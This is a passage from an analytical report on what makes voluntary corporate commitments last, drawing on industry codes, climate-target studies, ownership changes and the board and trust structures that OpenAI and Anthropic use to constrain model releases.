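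Companies that make DNA to order have a weaker arrangement. A malicious customer could try to order part of a dangerous virus, so members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agree to screen both customers and the sequences they order. Screening takes staff time and sometimes means turning down a sale. The consortium has lasted longer than the banking alliance, probably in part because all its members would suffer if someone used synthetic DNA to cause an outbreak.

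The screening code for DNA suppliers has gaps in its coverage. Companies don't have to join, so a customer whom a member refuses can try a supplier that doesn't screen. A customer can also split an order among several companies or make the DNA on a laboratory machine. Even if members screen perfectly, the public is still exposed, and suppliers that don't screen save money. Each firm that stays out therefore makes membership less useful and adds to members' cost disadvantage.

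### The limit set by competition law

Governments forbid competitors to form cartels, and a strict industry code can look like one. If all the dye works in a town agree to clean their water and raise their prices by 3%, the agreement makes cloth more expensive for their customers. Competition law mainly protects customers, so a court may give little weight to the benefit to people downstream.

King and Lenox say antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry can impose on members who break its code, which is one reason Responsible Care relied on gentle pressure. Yet judging by the repeated game, penalties are among the best ways to keep firms from leaving. Competitors who want a lasting code may therefore have to choose between weak rules and legal risk.

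Even an untested legal threat can be enough to make firms abandon a shared commitment. The banks left their alliance because they feared lawsuits. The oil spill commission thought that before oil companies copied INPO, they would want assurances that nobody could later use their joint safety work as evidence of an antitrust violation. Any joint safety commitments among AI developers would face the same legal risk.

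Competitors can avoid the legal risk of punishing one another by letting someone else impose the penalty. An insurer and a regulator fill this role for nuclear plants, and unions and arbitrators fill it for clothing brands. The purpose of the agreement probably matters too, because agreeing to withhold a product reduces what customers can buy, while sharing safety methods does not. A government can remove most of the legal risk by making the rule itself, though the code is then no longer voluntary.

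The codes in the table are too few and too different to prove which feature matters most, but both codes that collapsed lacked a serious penalty. Inspection alone did little for Responsible Care.

| Code | Cost to members | Coverage | Inspection | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers' broadcast ban | No radio or television advertising | Distillers, but not brewers or winemakers | Anyone could see a breach | Public criticism | Collapsed in 1996, after 48 years on television |
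| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Limits on lending, and later a fear of lawsuits | Nearly 150 banks at its peak | Banks reported on their own targets | Loss of membership at most | Closed in 2025, after four years |
| Responsible Care | Over 100 management practices, but no pollution limit | About a third of US chemical facilities in the 1990s | Self-assessment, then outside audits from 2005 | Expulsion, which the association didn't use in the 1990s | Still running; fewer accidents in its early years, but no cut in pollution compared with non-members |
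| INPO | About $950,000 per reactor in 2010, plus repairs | Every US nuclear operator | Teams drawn largely from other utilities, about every two years | Dearer insurance, pressure from other executives, and action by the regulator | Still running, with no departures |
| Bangladesh Accord | Inspections and help with the cost of repairs | About 200 brands | Independent inspectors, with public reports | Binding arbitration | Renewed in 2018 and later extended by a new agreement |
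| Bangladesh Alliance | Inspections and repairs | Walmart, Gap and other North American companies | Inspections under the companies' control | No binding claim for unions | Improved many factories during a five-year programme |
| Gene Synthesis Consortium | Staff time and some lost sales | Members only | Mostly the members' own screening | Little hold over firms outside | Still running, with gaps in coverage |

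## What predicts whether restraint lasts

A handful of industry codes is too few to show which features make restraint last. Researchers have followed far more corporate climate targets and have measured what happens to standards when a business changes hands. We should define a high cost and a weak penalty before using this evidence. Otherwise, anyone can explain a broken promise afterwards by saying that it must have cost too much.

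| Candidate predictor | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Cost relative to margin | The yearly cost of keeping the promise, divided by the profit the firm would make without it |
| Someone who repays the cost | The share of the cost that customers, staff, investors or others pay, and would stop paying if the firm broke its promise |
| Who can release the firm | The smallest group whose consent would end the promise, and whether the managers or owners choose its members |
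| Visible breaches | Whether an outsider could discover a breach within a year without relying on the firm's own account |
| Punished breaches | Whether someone has both the power and a reason to impose a penalty larger than the gain from the breach |
| Rivals bound | The share of the market, close substitutes included, that belongs to firms under the same obligation |
| Change of owner or funding | Whether control of the firm, or its main source of money, has changed hands since the promise |

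The clean dye works with a single rival scores 0.3 on cost, because its promise uses up $3 of every $10 of profit. In the town with many dye works, firms make no profit, so the score can't be calculated and any cost is too much. An observer could record the first six predictors on the day a firm makes its promise, but would have to watch for the seventh afterwards. A full test would record all seven for several hundred promises and follow each promise until it ended. Nobody seems to have done this, and each available study gives evidence on only two or three of the predictors.

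### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) counted how many companies met their emissions targets for 2020. They identified 1,041 firms with such targets from the answers companies give each year to CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate data. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

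| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target "disappeared" if the firm kept reporting to CDP but stopped mentioning the target before meeting it. For example, by 2020 the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, no longer mentioned its old target, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

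Among firms with a disclosed result, 88% succeeded, but that figure excludes the 320 firms whose targets disappeared. Based on their own figures, firms would have missed 63.2% of the disappeared targets for total emissions. If that share holds for all 320 firms, about 202 more failed, and the failure rate was 28% instead of 8.5%. Some firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one with a later date, so a disappearance isn't always a retreat. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

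Firms that missed their targets suffered almost no consequences. Among those whose sustainability reports Jiang and colleagues could find, only a third admitted the failure there, and the media covered the failures of just three of the 88 firms. Share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage and environmental ratings didn't change significantly afterward. Yet media tone and ratings had both improved when firms announced their targets. A firm could therefore benefit from announcing a target and lose almost nothing by missing it. In the repeated game between dye works, this is the case where the later loss *L* is close to zero and patience doesn't help sustain restraint.

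Kraft Heinz and FedEx were exceptions because news headlines reported their failures. Over the following ten days or so, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2% worse, and shareholders at both companies submitted environmental proposals the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, but both companies had disclosed the failure in their own reports. If reporters learn of a failure only when the firm discloses it, only honest firms are penalized, which gives other firms a reason to keep quiet.

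Outside scrutiny seems to help, and mandatory disclosure seems to be a poor substitute for it. Firms whose emissions received more media coverage met their targets more often, and fewer targets failed or disappeared in countries with a freer press. But more targets disappeared in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it openly, or that claims of success are less reliable where no law requires disclosure.

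Commitments also seem more likely to last when they cost less to keep. Firms in high-emitting industries met fewer targets, and energy companies had the highest share of targets that disappeared, about 39%. Industries such as health care and finance, which emit relatively little and can presumably cut their emissions more cheaply, had the best records.

### Cheap promises and demanding ones

Bolay, Bjørn and colleagues (2024), in *What drives companies’ progress on their emission reduction targets?*, measured progress while most targets were still running. Let *E* be the share of the promised cut that a firm has made and *T* the share of the time that has passed, each kept between 0 and 1. Their measure of progress is

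*P* = *E* − *T* + 1

A firm that has made 60% of its targeted emissions cut in 30% of the allotted time scores 1.3, and one exactly on schedule scores 1. Of 1,528 targets at 1,030 companies, 55% were on schedule or already met. For another 15%, emissions had fallen too slowly, and for the remaining 30%, they had stayed flat or risen.

Many of the successes cost the firm little or nothing. Firms had already met nearly a fifth of the targets in the year they set them, perhaps because they measured the cut from a year of unusually high emissions. These targets required a median cut of 1% a year, compared with 2% for the whole sample. Firms with more ambitious targets tended to fall further behind, unless the Science Based Targets initiative, an outside body that checks targets against climate goals, had approved the targets. Approval may strengthen a firm's resolve, but firms with a workable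 plan are also more likely to apply for it. Jiang and colleagues found no link between a target's ambition and outright failure.

Bolay and colleagues began with 120 possible explanations and tested 86 after removing those that overlapped. At the usual 5% threshold, about four would pass by chance, and 19 passed. Some of the results therefore deserve little weight. For example, firms made better progress if the board chair's pay depended on climate issues, but linking the chief executive's pay to them made no significant difference. A more plausible finding is that firms did better if they expected large financial gains from climate-related opportunities, such as more efficient production or new products. This fits the idea that firms keep a promise longer when they can recover its cost.

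Firms seldom make very expensive promises, so studies of targets include few of them. Insurance Journal's *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren’t Credible, Study Finds* (2025) reports that more than 95% of the companies in one assessment had a policy commitment to act on climate, but only 2% had disclosed plans to shift their capital spending to match their long-term goals.

Pledges to reach net zero emissions by about 2050 put off most of the cost until the managers who signed them have retired. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, studied 1,972 large companies, of which 70 had such a pledge in 2019 and 1,236 had one in 2024. They matched firms that pledged with similar firms that hadn't, and compared how both groups changed. Emissions didn't fall sharply after a pledge, though the estimates are consistent with a slow decline. Some of the more demanding management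 practices improved, but the improvement often began before the pledge, and firms that already managed climate issues well were more likely to sign. A pledge may therefore reflect a firm's existing practices more than it changes its later ones.

Voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms or plants sign up to standards beyond the law, raise the same selection problem. They also vary widely in structure, as Coglianese and Borck (2009) note in their research review, *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, so a single verdict on all of them would mean little. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* warns officials not to expect too much from schemes that simply recognise and reward good practice.

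Independent checks may explain some of the differences between programmes. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* evaluated ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside verification, at thousands of American manufacturing plants. Plants that adopted the standard were already cleaner than others and improved further afterwards, unlike members of unverified programmes. Yet outside audits changed little at Responsible Care, which had no emissions limit for an auditor to enforce.

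### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of America's largest companies, declared that its members would deliver value to all stakeholders, including workers and communities, not only shareholders. The economist Luigi Zingales called the declaration "a marketing ploy with no real bite", according to Fortune (2021).

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, tested the pledge by reading the signatories' corporate documents. A real change of purpose would have required the companies to revise documents such as their governance guidelines. Bebchuk and Tallarita found hardly any such revisions and concluded that the pledge was mostly for show.

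Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories had already scored better in 2019 on their treatment of employees, human rights and emissions. These results are compatible with the less favorable account if better-behaved companies were more willing to sign and signing changed little.

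The statement would be hard to break because it set no amount that a company must spend on its workers and named nobody who could complain. A company could claim to be following it whether it closed a factory or kept it open, so the statement's survival since 2019 is no evidence that costly commitments last.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement protected the company's social mission much better than most such agreements do. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to look after the mission and could continue the activism and charitable work its founders had begun in 1978. The arrangement lasted two decades without serious conflict. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), relations began to break down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling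 ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank.

Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors later sued Unilever. They accused Unilever of censoring Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza, forcing out a chief executive who supported the brand's activism, and failing to make payments promised in a 2022 settlement. Those payments included $2.5 million for Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

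In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then introduced a new code of conduct and retroactive term limits, and six of Ben & Jerry's eight directors left the board (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026), including its chair, Anuradha Mittal. Greenfield had already resigned in protest.

In August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the two claims about missed payments survived in full. On this reading, the board was responsible for guarding the company's mission but had little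 power to defend its own membership in court. Beneficiaries of a public benefit corporation are in a similar position, since only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue.

A few days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen says the appointments were improper, while a company spokesperson says they follow the merger agreement. The new directors have experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). The mission may therefore continue, though perhaps on subjects that trouble the owner less. The foundation said in July that its operations were at risk unless its funding resumed, and Magnum replied that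 it was "firmly committed" to providing it (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive behaviour and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called this a campaign to intimidate her, and the court has not ruled on the counterclaims. Whoever is right, an independent board needs an outside check, because without one the owner has a reason, or an excuse, to replace the board.

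Ben & Jerry's social mission lasted more than twenty years after the company's sale to Unilever in 2000, so a sale doesn't always end a commitment. The conflict began under the same owner in 2021, when the mission became more costly because the West Bank decision upset some American investors. But the largest change to the board came only after the spin-off, and the new owner could make it because the original protections allowed it.

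### Private equity and nursing homes

Measuring how much a new owner usually matters requires data on more than one company. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which borrow heavily to buy businesses and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Their data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes from 2000 to 2017 and 4.2 million short-stay patients. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of those homes in 128 deals.

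After a private-equity purchase, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average rate. This understates the harm, because the homes also began to admit healthier patients. To correct for that, the researchers compared patients who lived closer to a private-equity home with patients who lived closer to another home, since distance predicted which home people chose but not how ill they were. By this estimate, going to a private-equity home raised the death rate by 11%. If about 15 in 100 patients would otherwise have died, as the first estimate implies, that is roughly 1.7 more deaths for every 100 patients.

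The homes also changed how they spent money. Nursing assistants, who help patients move and wash, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while interest payments more than tripled. Official quality ratings fell, but the homes employed more registered nurses and seem to have maintained care for the sickest patients.

Gupta and colleagues compared each home before and after its buyout, which controls for lasting differences between homes, and found no sign of decline before the buyouts. They acknowledge that buyers didn't choose homes at random. They also discuss contrary research, including a study of five chains in Ohio that found little evidence of worse quality. Another study found that private equity increased nurse staffing where local competition was strong and reduced it where competition was weak, the opposite of what we would expect if competition always made firms behave worse.

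These homes were already run for profit and had made no special public pledge, so the study is about the ordinary standards that patients rely on and can't easily check. Those standards are probably the easiest for a new owner to lower. Government programmes supply 75% of an average home's revenue, and quality fell mainly at homes that depended more than most on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Patients didn't pay most of the bill themselves, so the owner lost few customers when quality fell. A buyer would have less to gain from lowering quality at a business whose customers notice bad service.

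### When politics turns against a promise

A change of government can replace the penalty for breaking a promise with a penalty for keeping it, for everyone at once. In 2025 many companies came under political pressure to give up climate commitments, and banks left their net-zero alliance partly because they feared lawsuits if they stayed. Claims Journal reported in September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture had settled with the US Justice Department over its diversity policies.

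Even so, most companies didn't abandon their climate targets. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* found that the number of net zero targets kept growing during the year and that rollbacks were "the exception". DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* reports that 14.2% of listed companies had targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, up from 9.3% in 2024.

Like totals of certified B Corps, these totals don't show how many companies left, because new members offset departures. The share could have risen from 9.3% to 14.2% even if a fifth of the earlier companies had dropped out, as long as newcomers made up 6.8% of all listed companies. A firm can also officially keep its target while delaying the spending, and the experience of 2020 suggests that hardly anyone would notice before the deadline.

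DevelopmentAid says that most companies were strengthening their climate efforts quietly. When politicians are hostile to a commitment, keeping quiet about it protects the firm, but it also makes the commitment harder to enforce because supporters can't see a breach as easily.

Firms that have committed to speaking out can't go quiet in this way. The lawsuit over Ben & Jerry's also alleges an effort to suppress criticism of Donald Trump as his second term began. In June 2026 Cohen said that Magnum was destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising the president, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026). Magnum says Ben & Jerry's is still a "bold voice for social justice".

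Political pressure works through these three predictors, so it doesn't need to be a separate one. It can raise the cost of keeping a promise, frighten away the customers or investors who rewarded the firm for it, and change which conduct brings a penalty. A firm that scored well on all three in 2021 could score badly in 2025 without changing its behavior.

### Grading the predictors

A predictor counts as well supported here if at least one study comparing many firms or communities accounts reasonably well for selection effects, and evidence from another setting agrees. It counts as suggestive if the evidence mostly points one way but selection effects or another predictor could explain the pattern. It counts as untested if only theory and single cases support it.

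| Predictor | Grade | Main reason | Hard to separate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost relative to margin | Well supported | Kibbutzim that the debt crisis hit harder gave up equal pay sooner; high-emitting industries met fewer targets | Repayment, change of owner |
| Someone who repays the cost | Suggestive | Some shoppers and investors do pay, but no study follows promises after the payments stop | Cost |
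| Who can release the firm | Well supported for ownership, suggestive for conduct | Foundations rarely give up control, while building societies converted once the law let members vote for it | Change of owner, founders' convictions |
| Visible breaches | Suggestive | Firms with more media coverage met more targets, but audits and disclosure laws have mixed results | Punishment |
| Punished breaches | Suggestive | Codes with serious penalties lasted, and many targets disappeared where there were none | Visibility, rivals bound |
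| Rivals bound | Untested | The distillers' ban shows the danger of leaving out close substitutes, but it is one case | Punishment, regulation |
| Change of owner or funding | Well supported for owners, suggestive for funding | Care worsened after nursing homes changed hands, and no converted building society is still independent | Cost, who can release the firm |

The grade for cost applies only to the direction of its effect. None of these studies measures the cost of a promise as a share of the firm's margin, so we don't know whether the danger begins when a promise takes a tenth of profit or half of it. The grade for change of owner rests largely on standards that nobody had formally promised to keep. An explicit promise might survive a change of owner better, as the one at Ben & Jerry's did for two decades, or worse, if the buyer sees an expensive promise as the easiest cost to cut.

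The effects of visibility and punishment are the hardest to separate, because nobody can punish a breach they don't know about. FedEx and Kraft Heinz had both press coverage and a fall in their share price, while most firms that missed their targets had neither. CDP could separate the two effects by publicising the results of a random half of expired targets. If the publicised firms then did better than the others on their next targets, even without a penalty, visibility alone would explain the difference.

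A firm that is losing money, as Allbirds was, is more likely to be sold and to drop an expensive promise. A researcher who looks only at the sale may therefore blame the buyer for what the losses caused.

Codes that bind a large share of their market usually also have strong enforcement, as they do among American nuclear operators and under the Bangladesh Accord. To measure the effect of coverage alone, a researcher would need to compare codes that have similar penalties but bind different shares of their markets.

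Founders who choose strong legal constraints, such as giving their companies to a foundation, also tend to have strong convictions, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes restraint last. The building societies give better evidence because Parliament loosened the constraints on all of them in 1986, whatever their boards believed.

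## How AI developers have written their missions into ownership and law

Parliament wrote the building societies' constraints, so it could loosen them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have had to design most of their own constraints. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity and is still controlled by one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a trust choose most of its board. Both also raise money from investors who want a profit.

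Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, count only three firms that have let self-appointed people override investors for a mission sharply at odds with the investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. Bosch and Patagonia have owners with a mission but no outside investors to override. Novo Nordisk has both an owner with a mission and outside investors, but Fried and Reiter think its foundation wants much the same things as its other shareholders.

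### OpenAI's first two structures

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, OpenAI's application for tax exemption gave its goal as advancing AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. But training large models soon cost more than donors would give, and a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares.

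In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. For example, if a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion.

The cap on investors' returns cost them nothing unless OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, and it gave nobody a reason to delay a risky product. Any restraint on the company's conduct had to come from the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company and chose its own members without a vote from investors.

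### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but most of the staff threatened to leave and investors put pressure on the board. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

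An independent review found that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. But Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's mission required it. The board could not use its full legal control against a popular chief executive, but if the review is right, the dismissal did not test a safety commitment.

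Ownership gives less control over a company that depends mainly on its employees, because they can resign. The foundation that controls Carlsberg could replace every manager and still have the breweries. If OpenAI's employees had resigned, its board would have kept the computers and models but lost most of the people who knew how to improve them. Part of those employees' pay also depended on the company's value. A Harvard Law Review note that Fried and Reiter cite calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the mission.

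Fried and Reiter argue that the directors failed because they nearly wiped out the investors and because many of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with it. The second reason is weaker, since some of those researchers might have left anyway.

### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, becoming a public benefit corporation and removing the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%.

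The foundation's control comes from special Class N stock, not from that stake. The stock gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the directors. They belong to a coalition that has campaigned against the restructuring, and they present this as a danger to investors. It could help the mission, because a foundation without ordinary shares would gain nothing from a higher share price. But the foundation would then be an extreme case of what Thomsen and Hansmann warn about, a foundation whose votes far exceed its share of the capital.

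OpenAI couldn't make these changes alone. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that his office secured three concessions through a year-and-a-half investigation: OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California. Delaware's attorney general completed her review the same day.

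A memorandum with California set out the terms in more detail. The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. These terms are much more specific than Patagonia's aim of saving the planet because they state what can be done and who can do it.

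The committee would normally have to overrule a decision that managers had already made. Under OpenAI's procedure, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee never halted a release, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had found every model safe or had lacked the information or courage to object.

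Critics worry most about the overlap between the two boards. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still prefers the settlement to earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

OpenAI has responded by keeping some foundation directors off the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This separation helps when deciding whether to halt a model, because Kolter's committee can make that decision. It helps less if the foundation needs to replace the company's directors, because many of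 the foundation's directors sit on both boards and would be voting on their own removal.

Aguilar and Bracy add that the company's articles give the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining the term. The term presumably covers decisions about a new model that could help someone make a weapon. It is less clear whether it covers spending less on testing, or releasing a model a month earlier because a rival has just released one.

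### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, a founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued it for abandoning the purpose for which he had given money. He argued mainly that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would have obliged OpenAI to use them only for the original mission. In May 2026 the court dismissed the suit because he had filed it too late.

The dismissal protected OpenAI from Musk, but it didn't settle whether the restructuring had breached a charitable trust or how far a donor can hold an AI company to its founding promise. For now, the two attorneys general are best placed to enforce OpenAI's mission. California's attorney general has confirmed that an investigation of OpenAI is still under way, according to Aguilar and Bracy.

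This is a stronger check than most firms in earlier sections had, because an attorney general doesn't depend on OpenAI for income and can go to court. But both attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties. A successor who wanted to attract AI companies, or who thought the conditions were hurting the state's economy, might enforce them less strictly.

### Anthropic's seven board seats

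Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a business and chose to make it a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. A special class of shares, Class T, lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an explanation by the trust's outside lawyers.

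When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it kept the trust and added new classes of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, sets them out:

| Stock | Holder | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Elects most of the board | None |
| Class F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | None |
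| Class A | The public and other investors | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |

Class N stock carries control of the board at OpenAI but no general vote at Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the sale and Google 13.4%, so the holders of more than a quarter of the company have no say in who runs it.

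The board has seven seats:

| Seat | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The trust |
| 2 | The trust |
| 3 | The trust |
| 4 | Stockholders |
| 5 | Stockholders |
| 6 | Stockholders |
| 7 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

The founders decide who fills the three stockholder seats. Even if every holder of Class A stock voted against them, they would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, the founders vote as a block when a majority of them agree, so four of the seven can choose all three directors. If they can't form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportion as the ordinary stockholders' votes.

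News reports differ on whether the trust chooses three or four directors, depending on how they count the seventh seat. Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, says that this director can't join or leave the board without the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the committee rejects the trust's choice, it can put the matter to an employee vote. The same applies if the trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct.

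Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls most of its board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, says that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the nominating committee. The exemption has therefore allowed a founder to help limit the trust's power.

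In October 2026 the Amodeis and venture capital investor Yasmin Razavi held the three stockholder seats. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings of Netflix, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The remaining trust seat had been empty since May.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many, and must tell the nominating committee about an appointment in advance. Neil Shah, a global health specialist, chairs the trust. The other members are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

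None of the four made a career in AI safety. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted before Stubbs joined that the trust seemed to lack expertise in keeping AI systems under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can replace a director without being engineers, but they need to recognise when a model is dangerous, and they may have to rely on the company to tell them.

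### How the trust can lose its powers

In 2023 the lawyers for Anthropic's trust described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. The provision also gave the trustees a reason to avoid any decision that might unite the investors against them.

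Outsiders could not judge how easily investors might use the failsafe. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter in force before the offering required the trust's consent to convert its Class T stock into ordinary shares. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

After the offering, the founders and employees matter more than outside investors. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. This arrangement is harder to undo than the one at Allbirds, where insiders could remove the environmental purpose by themselves. But Anthropic's employees aren't neutral. Although Class E stock pays them nothing, many also own ordinary shares, which would lose value if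 a dispute with the trust stopped a profitable product.

Once most of the founders have left, their Class F stock will disappear and ordinary stockholders will elect the three directors. The board will then split into three groups that face election in different years, which makes a hostile takeover slower. A buyer who acquired every voting share would still face a majority chosen by the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Anthropic has also planned for someone outside the mission getting hold of the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

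### If the trust wants a model withheld

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would raise its revenue by 10%. The trustees think the model could help terrorists make a biological weapon and want Anthropic to delay the release by six months, but the chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so the delay would cost about $3.4 billion. The company had no operating profit to cover that. It lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. It also had $70.7 billion of contractual payments due in the twelve months from the end of September, or about $5.9 billion a month. But it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, and the delay would use only 3% of that. Anthropic could afford to delay one model, but delaying every model while its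 rivals released theirs would be harder.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions. It would have to do so indirectly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers and would have to go through the effort of removing directors. Before the offering, the charter required Anthropic to warn the trust about some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gave the trust time to act through the board.

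The trustees would first ask the directors they had chosen to put the release to a vote. Even this could be difficult. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board. If the board did vote, the three stockholder directors might support the chief executive and the trust's three directors might oppose him, which would leave the decision to the seventh director.

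If the seventh seat were empty, the vote would be tied three to three. Under the earlier charter, the chief executive broke ties. If that rule still applied, the company would release the model, so the vacancy would have the same effect as an extra vote for the founders.

If one of the trust's own directors also favoured release, the trustees could replace that director, or even all three of their directors, without anyone's permission. But they would still have only three certain votes out of seven. To get a fourth, they would need the seventh director to agree, or they would have to replace him. The nominating committee could refuse the replacement, since disagreeing about a release isn't misconduct, and pass the decision to the employees.

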